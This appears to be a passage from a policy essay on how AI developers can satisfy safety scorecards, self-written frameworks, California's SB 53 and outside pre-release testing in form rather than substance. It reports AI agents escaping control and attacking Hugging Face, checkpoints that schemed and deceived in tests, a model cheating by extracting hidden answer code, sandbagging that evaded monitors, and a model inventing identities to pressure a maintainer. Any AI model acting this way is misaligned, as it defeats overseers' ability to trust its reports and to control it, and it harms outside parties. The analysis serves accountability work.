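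Wang and colleagues took the wording of their indicators from the White House text. OpenAI's score of 83% corresponds to 25 of the 30 indicators. Seven indicators concern public reporting and three concern the security of model weights, so a company can raise its score more by publishing than by guarding its models. The mean score for weight security was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. Some of these companies may have good security without disclosing it, because only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that protecting weights is a poor fit for signatories that largely do not develop models.

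*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by six researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, takes its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they calculate that a company that adopted all the best practices found in the other frameworks would score 54%, three times the median, so higher scores seem feasible. They acknowledge that a written commitment may not match practice and that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. A company could therefore reach 54% by copying its competitors' best clauses, without changing how it tests its models.

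The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Wan and colleagues produce, measures openness about a company's whole business, including its data, computing power and effect on the economy. IBM's score of 95 therefore shows that it is the most open of the 13 companies, but not that it is the safest. The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added indicators and made several existing ones stricter. The team also scored four companies for the first time, and two of them tied for last place. But some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was among the top scorers in both openness and improvement.

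The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade the companies in each area and let them decide how much weight to give each indicator. Unlike a yes-or-no indicator, this lets a grader mark down a document that exists but is thin. However, outsiders cannot reconstruct a grade, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It adds that it may undervalue things that leave few documents, such as safety culture.

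Reviewers' views can affect grades too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risks and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add the safety controls they need.

The scorecards sometimes disagree because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues ranked OpenAI first, but it was second to last among the six companies that the transparency index has scored in all three editions. Meta fell from first of those six in 2023 to last in 2025, yet Wang and colleagues gave it at least 60%. Their evidence stopped at the end of 2024, so some of the difference may reflect later changes.

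### Whether the score becomes a target

Scorecards are partly meant to change what companies do, and companies do respond. For the 2024 transparency index, the researchers asked developers to submit reports instead of relying only on public information. The mean score rose from 37 to 58. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company that was also in the 2023 index released some. If the aim is openness, this was a success. It becomes a problem when a regulator or customer treats the score as evidence of safety.

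Part of a company's score reflects the effort it puts into being scored. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher. A communications team could do much of that work without involving the people who test the models. The 2025 index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. If so, their behavior resembles the threshold effect that Bevan and Hood looked for in English health care.

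In the AI Safety Index, the three leading companies got their best grades for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future AI. Information sharing counts for a sixth of the overall score, and one of its ten indicators is whether the company answered a survey from the institute that publishes the index. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that taking part "shows that they care". Companies might also take part to improve their grade. Their answers still provide useful facts that might otherwise stay private, such as how outside testers are tied to the company.

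None of this shows that a developer has cut back on safety work to improve its score. Under the multitask model, the first place to look for such a shift is in the indicators that a company can satisfy with a document written without its safety staff.

### Reporting standards

A standard for what system cards should contain can make omissions easier to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites one called STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025 for reporting evaluations, starting with tests for chemical and biological risks. If a standard required Halden to state which checkpoint it tested and how it scored refusals, any reader could see what was wrong with the weekend quiz. To hide the problem, Halden's staff would have to write something false, which is riskier for them than leaving something out.

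*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that collects published test results in a common format and scores how fully developers have reported them. Its designers warn that these scores do not show whether an evaluation was thorough or whether its result is good enough for a given use. Halden could get a perfect completeness score for its quiz by filling in every field, even though the quiz is a bad test.

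*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that developers who publish safety claims at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, release the materials behind those claims as well as describe them. To check some claims about how training changed a model, for example, outsiders would need the original checkpoint, the training settings, the evaluation software and the reward model, a program that scores answers during training. Developers almost never release the evaluation software or the reward model.

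Other researchers could use such materials to rerun a test and check whether the score holds up. A company would find it much harder to meet that standard with paperwork alone. Some tests, such as those on biological weapons, are too dangerous to publish. Developers would have to give the materials for those tests in confidence to a regulator or another trusted reader, and the public would have to rely on that reader's judgement.

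## Safety rules that developers write for themselves

Halden did not write the STREAM reporting standard, so it can't loosen the requirements when a result looks bad. But a developer writes its own safety framework. It chooses which risks to cover, how dangerous a model must be before stronger safeguards apply, and what those safeguards are. Its own staff then judge whether a model has reached that point, and its managers can amend the rules. So a company may keep every promise in its framework because it does careful work or because it promised very little.

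### Wording, thresholds and revisions

Suppose a developer called Halden promises in its safety framework that two biologists will spend six weeks testing the release version of each model. Anyone with access to timesheets and test logs could check that. If Halden instead promises "appropriate testing", a weekend quiz would be enough to keep the promise. Halden's staff might have good reasons to prefer the looser wording. They can't know which tests will be informative in a year, and a fixed list could oblige them to run useless ones. But the looser wording also protects them if they run out of time.

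OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, combines commitments that outsiders can check with much looser wording. OpenAI promises to publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days, and outsiders can check whether it meets that deadline. But it uses tiers to estimate risks only "where appropriate and practicable", and it decides whether a model has reached a threshold partly through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The company also writes that it "may" seek advice from outside experts, so it could seek none without breaking a promise.

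The thresholds leave room for judgement too. For "loss of control", where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, OpenAI's second tier covers a model that matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. The third covers one that beats the best experts at most complex projects and that monitoring cannot reliably catch. Two honest teams could place the same model in different tiers. The team that chooses the tier works for the company that wants to launch the model. Holden Karnofsky felt the pressure of this conflict of interest at Anthropic, where crossing the next thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown.

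Developers do sometimes announce that a model has crossed a risk threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's older Preparedness Framework and one that no previous OpenAI model had reached. That rating required stronger safeguards, but OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra that month. Karnofsky's colleagues, by contrast, would have had to stop or slow down. Staff probably find it easier to admit that a model is dangerous if the company can accept the consequences.

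A company can also change a rule as a model approaches it. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, after Astra neared the critical threshold. The timing looks suspicious, but a company also learns most about the flaws in its rules from a near miss. OpenAI was also paying for new monitoring at the time, which added about 20% to computing costs.

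The blogger thezvi expects any frontier lab to modify or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects labs to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it is technically below it. If he is right, developers' judgement matters more than their written rules, and outsiders will learn less than they expect from comparing a model with the written threshold. He would prefer companies to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count.

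### What California's law adds

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, turned these documents into legal obligations. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage to property. It must follow the framework and not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. Fines depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. But the law leaves most of the framework's content to the company. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that has accused OpenAI of breaking the law. He described the duty as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", along with being honest about it.

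New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The Illinois law's annual independent audits make it more likely that somebody will notice a broken promise, but they do less to address a weak one, such as a promise of "appropriate testing".

The fines are small compared with the cost of a late launch. Suppose Halden has promised the six-week test, and finishing it would delay a launch by two weeks, at a cost of $10 million a week. If Halden skips the test, it has a 50% chance of paying one maximum fine. The delay would cost $20 million, which is 40 times the expected fine of $0.5 million. Based on these amounts alone, Halden would break its promise.

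The threat to its reputation could still deter Halden from skipping the test. A company might lose customers, staff and the goodwill of other regulators if California caught it breaking its own safety rules. If Halden has a 50% chance of getting caught, skipping the test costs more than the delay once the damage to its reputation exceeds $39 million. Damage that large is plausible for a company that sells to banks and governments. But if vague wording cuts the chance of a proven breach to 5%, the damage would have to exceed $399 million, because both the fine and the damage become less likely.

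Raising the fine would give a company more reason to keep the promises it has already made, but it could also make its future promises vaguer. Even if Halden intends to run the six-week test, it might expect to fall short at one launch in ten, because a biologist leaves or a late change to the model uses up the time. With a 50% chance of detection, a $1 million fine makes the promise cost Halden an average of $50,000 per launch. A $100 million fine makes it cost $5 million. If a precise promise earns Halden $2 million in goodwill, Halden will make it under the small fine but promise only "appropriate testing" under the large one.

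A regulator can avoid this by setting a minimum that companies can't weaken through their own rules, such as the EU code's requirement to give officials random samples from each relevant evaluation. The regulator then has to know what good testing involves, and California left that judgment to developers partly because they knew more about testing.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The first public dispute over SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required models with that rating to have special safeguards against behaviour such as deceiving users or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

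OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the system card it published with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, basing this on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement because it had no definitive test. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

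OpenAI may have described its original intention accurately. But it wrote the rule, chose the tests, judged the results, and explained what the rule meant when it released a model whose compliance depended on that explanation. The Midas Project argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the launch.

In May OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. OpenAI described it as a public document "focused on specific regulatory obligations". It covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI continued to use the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond its legal duties.

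In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times, when it released the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models' system cards had no sections matching the four categories and did not mention the tiers. If each release counted as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

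OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and the newer document explained how those practices met specific regulations. OpenAI had also published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework.

This reply is fairly convincing for cybersecurity. The new framework's third cyber tier covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI described Astra's "Critical" ability in nearly the same terms, so readers could work out the missing tier. The reply is weaker for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project. Readers had most reason to ask about this category because the Hugging Face break-in happened only two months before Astra's release.

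The newer framework's wording partly supports each side. OpenAI can point to the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" and to a warning that its loss-of-control tiers are exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement. It described no tiers for harmful manipulation, so it could hardly have assigned one. But OpenAI also wrote, without qualification, that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before accepting a model's remaining risk. It added that it documents the results in a model report and publishes details when a model launches, in system cards or elsewhere.

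Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether staff assigned the tiers and didn't publish them, or never assigned them. Leaving them unpublished would be mainly a failure of disclosure, while never assigning them would be closer to decoupling, with safety teams still working from the old document after a legal one went up on the website. OpenAI's records could settle the question, since the company promised to document why it considers each model's risks acceptable. If that document for Astra gives a loss-of-control tier and is dated before the launch, the charge of hollow compliance becomes much weaker.

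As of early December 2026, neither the state nor a court had announced a decision on the missing tiers. In February, the California Attorney General's Office had declined to confirm or deny any investigation. It served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described an investigation of the Hugging Face attack and broader monitoring of the industry's compliance with California law.

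That month OpenAI also cancelled the release of a newer Astra model, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). A company that neglects its paperwork can still hold back a model for safety reasons, and a regulator who looked only at published tiers would miss that more important decision.

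### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

After the 2026 revision that critics saw as a broken promise to pause, Anthropic made further changes to its rules before its second Risk Report of the year. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons, as well as changes to its rules on redactions and outside review.

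A new threshold may be better than the old one. After METR criticized its staff survey, Anthropic had good reasons to look for something easier to measure. But when a company changes the threshold and the model together, readers can't easily tell which change produced a reassuring result. Anthropic could make this clearer by applying the old threshold to the new model one last time.

Some of the August report's findings were unfavourable to Anthropic. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of its 186 pages, points out that two of the four kinds of risk had risen in severity, though neither above "low". Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of the scale on its best tests.

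METR examined that last judgement in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The disagreement about the threshold matters even though METR agreed about the risk, because an early warning threshold is useful only if a company recognises a crossing while the danger is still low.

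The disagreement seems to be about whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic wrote privately that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

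Suppose the best estimate is 1.97 and the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true figure exceeds two is then about 46%. "Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately describes the best estimate, but few readers would guess that the chance of being wrong was almost even. If the estimate was probably too high, as Anthropic believed, that chance would be lower, but a crossing would still be plausible.

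A company that has to answer yes or no therefore gains a lot from a small difference. It could instead commit in advance to treating a threshold as crossed unless it can rule that out with, say, 90% confidence. OpenAI wrote in its framework that it has sometimes treated models as over a threshold because it couldn't rule out a crossing, but it did not promise to do so every time.

The public learned of the gap between Anthropic's two versions because Anthropic let METR read both. METR's companion *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders still can't fully check METR's view.

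### The case for trusting developers first

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, defends the design of SB 53. It argues that if lawmakers write detailed rules now, they may lock in methods that stop working within a year, but if they wait, they leave the public exposed. Developers have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and makes them disclose the evidence. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use what they learn to write better rules.

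The American Enterprise Institute also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The history of AI testing supports both arguments. If California had written Anthropic's best tests from early 2026 into law, developers would now have to run tests their models have already outgrown.

OpenAI's missing tiers also partly support this design, because without a published framework the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare with the system cards. A company can also promise more than any legislature would require, and the law makes those promises harder to abandon quietly.

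The argument depends on the second half of the slogan. Ziosi and her co-authors write that California should not stop at SB 53, and that it still needs stronger capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents. They also discuss how detailed frameworks should be, which matters for the problem of vague promises. The report discloses that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to the California Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI, all of which have a stake in the answer.

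Checking has been slow so far. Three months after the Midas Project published its allegation, California had neither cleared OpenAI nor charged it over the tiers. Meanwhile, OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It made the request in August, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face.

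### Liability for false safety claims

States also have older laws against misleading the public, which cover what a company tells its customers as well as what it writes in a framework. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53, on its first page.

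Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it failed to follow its internal policies. He also alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had already escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations.

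If Bonta wins, a cautiously worded framework will protect a developer less than its lawyers might hope. A company could write "where appropriate" throughout its framework and still be liable for a confident blog post about its monitoring. A win would also show that the state can compare public assurances with internal practice, which is the comparison most likely to expose hollow compliance. But Bonta sued after an attack with an outside victim. An attorney general would have much weaker grounds for suing over thin testing that has not yet caused visible harm.

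The Florida Attorney General's Office is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's law on unfair and deceptive trade practices. It accuses them of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe while the chatbot encouraged self-harm and violence. The state also wants to hold Altman personally liable. Personal liability could be a stronger deterrent, because a fine that is trivial for a company may be large for the person who approves a launch.

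Federal action is at an earlier stage. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites late-September reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

Candid statements can also create legal risk. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair-competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' warnings at length, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits use these warnings to argue that the companies knew about the danger and carried on. A developer's lawyers could conclude from the two California suits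 that reassuring the public and warning it are both risky, and advise the company to publish as little as SB 53 allows.

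## Outside testing of a model that differs from the one released

If lawyers persuade developers to publish less, outsiders will depend more on independent testers. But these testers usually work before a launch, while the developer is still changing the model, so they may test a different version from the one customers get. Halden's outside laboratory had four days with the April checkpoint of a model released on 1 June, yet Halden could truthfully say that an independent laboratory had tested its model before release.

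### How a model changes before release

A developer may keep training a model for weeks after an outside test, usually to make it better at coding, science or long tasks. If that training also makes the model better at dangerous tasks, the test results understate the risk of the released version. They overstate it if the training removes a fault.

A difference in safety tuning, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, can mislead testers in either direction. If they want to know how often the model helps a would-be attacker, a checkpoint from before the tuning will look worse than the product. If they want to know what the model can do, refusals hide its abilities, as they did in Halden's quiz. A later version that refuses less often could score much higher without being more capable.

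New tools and more computing at run time mostly make earlier tests too reassuring. With more computing, a model can reason for longer or make more attempts. A model that solves a task in 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Developers also build new products on a model after its launch. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and 26 days later added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

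An outside test overstates the released product's risk if the developer later adds a filter, and understates it if the developer loosens one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two products share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. A test of Fable could therefore greatly understate the risk of Mythos. Written instructions can also affect results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions reports that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions it gets on Anthropic's consumer website.

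### Early versions and short tests in 2025

In February 2025, METR received an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the release. In April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025).

The Decoder's account of the same report adds that OpenAI sometimes tested checkpoints that it then developed further. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were essentially the same as the models it released. That may well have been true, but outsiders would have needed test results from both versions to check it.

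The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run some of its most demanding misuse tests only on older, less capable models. In these tests, staff give a model extra training on specialist data to see how much it could help a determined misuser, for instance with a biological weapon. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave a result of this kind for GPT-4o but none for newer models. A reader who saw that OpenAI used such tests could easily have assumed it had run them on o3-mini.

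Days later, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI concluded in its system card that neither model reached the "High" level in any of its three risk categories. METR had also tested the models, but Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes its warning that it had done so "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software around the model. METR expected more effort to produce higher scores, so its result was closer to a minimum for what o3 could do than a maximum. It also did not think testing before release was enough by itself to manage the risks.

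A month later, an early checkpoint looked worse than the released model. Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that the safety group Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early version, which schemed and deceived at high rates in Apollo's tests (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic said that problems in early training caused the behaviour and that it fixed them before release. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a related passage from the card about an early checkpoint that sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because Anthropic had trained it on published transcripts from its own research on deception.

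Apollo's outside test was useful because it warned Anthropic while there was still time to act. But the assurance that the problem had been fixed came from Anthropic itself. *Claude Opus 4*, a blog post about the system card, reports no mention of a new outside audit of the final version. Apollo could have repeated its test on that version, which would have given readers independent evidence of whether the repair had worked.

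Developers have much more reason to ask for a second test after an alarming result, which the new test might overturn, than after a reassuring one. If they retest only after alarming results, most of the remaining errors will make the model look safer than it is.

### What the terms of access decide

A promise of "pre-deployment testing" leaves most of the terms open. Halden could keep it in any of these ways.

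| Term | Hollow way | Sound way |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The laboratory tests the April checkpoint, and Halden writes that it tested "the model" | The laboratory tests the release version, or tests a late checkpoint and repeats part of the work on the release version |
| Number of days | The laboratory has four days | The laboratory has a month, and Halden will move the launch if the results require it |
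| Reasoning text | The laboratory sees only the model's final answers | The laboratory sees everything the model writes while working on a task |
| Access without safeguards | The laboratory uses the ordinary customer interface | The laboratory has the product as customers will get it and a copy without filters or refusals |
| Computing budget | Halden allows less computing per task than a paying customer can buy | The laboratory can match Halden's heaviest users and checks whether a bigger budget would raise the scores |

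Testers need days mainly because people have to read what the model did, find faulty tests and run them again. Even a developer's own staff can miss such faults. OpenAI set up HealthBench, a test of medical answers, wrongly for GPT-6 Astra and corrected the scores 19 days after publishing them. A laboratory with four days to test the model might never have noticed the mistake.

Reasoning text helps testers understand why a model got its score. A model may fail because it can't do a task, refuses to do it, or deliberately does badly. It may also pass by cheating. But reasoning text is becoming less dependable. OpenAI reports that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected.

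Testing a model without safeguards shows what someone could misuse it to do if the safeguards failed or the weights were stolen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports how well a version with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated influence campaign, though that version also differs slightly from the released product. Halden's laboratory would need access without safeguards to measure the danger and access with them to measure the protection.

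This kind of access also carries risks. In mid-2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave several models internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In one run, Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The code was not accepted, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It acknowledged that its setup had partly enabled the behaviour. The test therefore probably overstated the risk from the filtered version customers use, but it revealed behaviour that a test with the filters on might have missed.

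The right computing budget depends on the model. When METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025, it allowed two DeepSeek models 8 million tokens (pieces of text, each about a word or less) per run and the others 2 million. It also published a preliminary judgement that more tokens would not substantially help any model but one. Without such a judgement, readers can't tell whether a model lacked the ability to do a task or ran out of tokens. METR said it spent only about one workday on elicitation for each model.

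### What outside testers got in 2026

METR's summaries from 2026 describe its access in more detail than the phrase "independent testing" would, and they show how much the terms vary.

| Model and summary | What METR had | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (METR, 9 June) | Remote access, 38 hard software tasks and a little information from Anthropic | The tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities |
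| GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 26 June) | The final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning text and a setup guide | The model would not fully automate AI research, but METR had no robust measurement of its abilities |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 1 September) | Ten business days, visible reasoning, 212 benchmark scores and an interview with an employee | The model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks |
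| Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 22 September) | Ten business days and five tasks | METR did not try to verify Anthropic's thresholds or assess the model's alignment |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR, 9 November) | Remote access to an early checkpoint and some information from Anthropic | The model was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to fully automate AI research |

METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol came closest to the sound column, but its tests still did not produce a clear estimate of the model's time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40)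 if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

METR's observations for Mythos 5.2 dated from 23 September, 47 days before the release. The test could still be informative, because METR disclosed the date and its use of an early checkpoint, which may have behaved almost exactly like the released model. But readers of the summary had no comparison of the two versions.

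Four days before the launch, METR had also published its assessment of research inside Anthropic, which drew on much more internal information than its earlier observations had. METR referred readers of those observations to the new assessment. Someone who saw only that METR had tested the model would have missed the new assessment.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving the UK government's AI Security Institute access, although similar US organisations had it, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. By 25 September, Anthropic had declined to give access a second time, and OpenAI was reportedly set to withhold a model too, according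 to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. However, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists a section on testing by the institute in the system card for Mythos 5.2.

Journalists reported the missing test within about a week of Mythos 5.1's launch. A weak test is harder to notice because the tester's name still appears in the system card. A company that gave the institute two days with an old checkpoint might have received better press than Anthropic, which gave it no access.

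Testing only released models also leaves out any others a company may use internally. Anthropic's August Risk Report mentions two models that the company has no plans to release. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a finding that tests of public products could not have produced: AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge.

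### A bridging check

Testing only the finished model would avoid the mismatch but leave little time to fix anything before launch. A developer could instead have an outside laboratory test a late checkpoint thoroughly, then rerun a fixed part of the tests on the release version to check whether the results still apply. The laboratory would use the same tools, computing budget and scoring both times, and report the difference in results with its margin of error. It would agree with the developer in advance how large a difference requires a full retest, so that nobody can choose the limit after seeing the results.

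Suppose the laboratory uses 200 tasks. Halden's April checkpoint solves 80 and the release version solves 96, a rise of 8 percentage points. The release version solves 24 tasks that the checkpoint failed and fails 8 that the checkpoint solved. If b is the number of tasks gained, c the number lost and n the total, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives a standard error of about 2.8 points. The 95% margin of error is roughly twice that, or 5.4 points, so the true rise is probably between 2.6 and 13.4 points. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces the margin, which would be 9.7 points with a different set of 200 tasks for each.

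The wording of the trigger matters as much as the number in it. If Halden agreed to a full retest only when the measured rise exceeds 10 points, it would avoid one here, although the true rise could easily be larger than 10. A stricter rule would require a retest unless the laboratory can rule out a rise of 10 points, and Halden would then have to retest.

The stricter rule also removes the incentive to run a small check. If the check used only 20 tasks, and the released model gained three and lost one, the measured rise would be 10 points, with a margin of error of about 19 points. Halden could accurately report "no statistically significant change", but it could not rule out a rise of 10 points, so it would still have to retest.

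Developers and testers already use parts of this method. OpenAI tested Astra against a fixed set of prompts designed to get round its refusals and published 95% confidence intervals, but it compared Astra with older models, not a tested checkpoint with the release version. In November 2025, METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, partly because it found no risk-critical changes in the model's design, training incentives or opportunities to act. Such reasoning is a useful addition to a bridging check because a fixed set of tasks may miss an entirely new ability.

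Some measures are too noisy to show whether the released model is more capable than the one tested. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon could have doubled from 11 hours to 22 and stayed well within METR's margin of error. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks, Mythos 5 scored 159.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0. Their intervals overlap heavily, but the overlap doesn't show that the two models are equally capable. The laboratory should choose tasks that the checkpoint solves some of the time, since tasks it always solves can't show an improvement and impossible tasks can't show any difference. It should also keep the tasks secret so that Halden can't train the model on them.

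A large drop in measured dangerous ability should trigger a retest, as a rise should. If the release version does much worse than the checkpoint, it may have started refusing the tasks or deliberately failing them, so the laboratory needs to read its reasoning and rerun the tasks on a copy that does not refuse. New tools need their own tests, and a loosened filter needs another round of attacks, even if Halden makes the change months after launch.

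## Safety tests chosen or run so that the model passes

Halden would learn very little from an outside laboratory's tests if almost any model would pass them, even after giving the laboratory the release version of its model. A model passes a test for dangerous abilities by scoring below a threshold, and a test of good behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, by scoring above one. In both cases, a pass is good evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would probably have failed.

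Suppose Halden's model has a 50% chance of being safe before the test, and safe models pass 90% of the time. If unsafe models pass 20% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is safe to 82%. If unsafe models pass 85% of the time, a pass raises it only to 51%. A developer can make passes this uninformative by choosing easy or irrelevant tests, by making little effort to bring out what the model can do, or by setting the pass mark after seeing the score. It can also run many tests and publish only the ones that went well.

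### Easy and irrelevant tests

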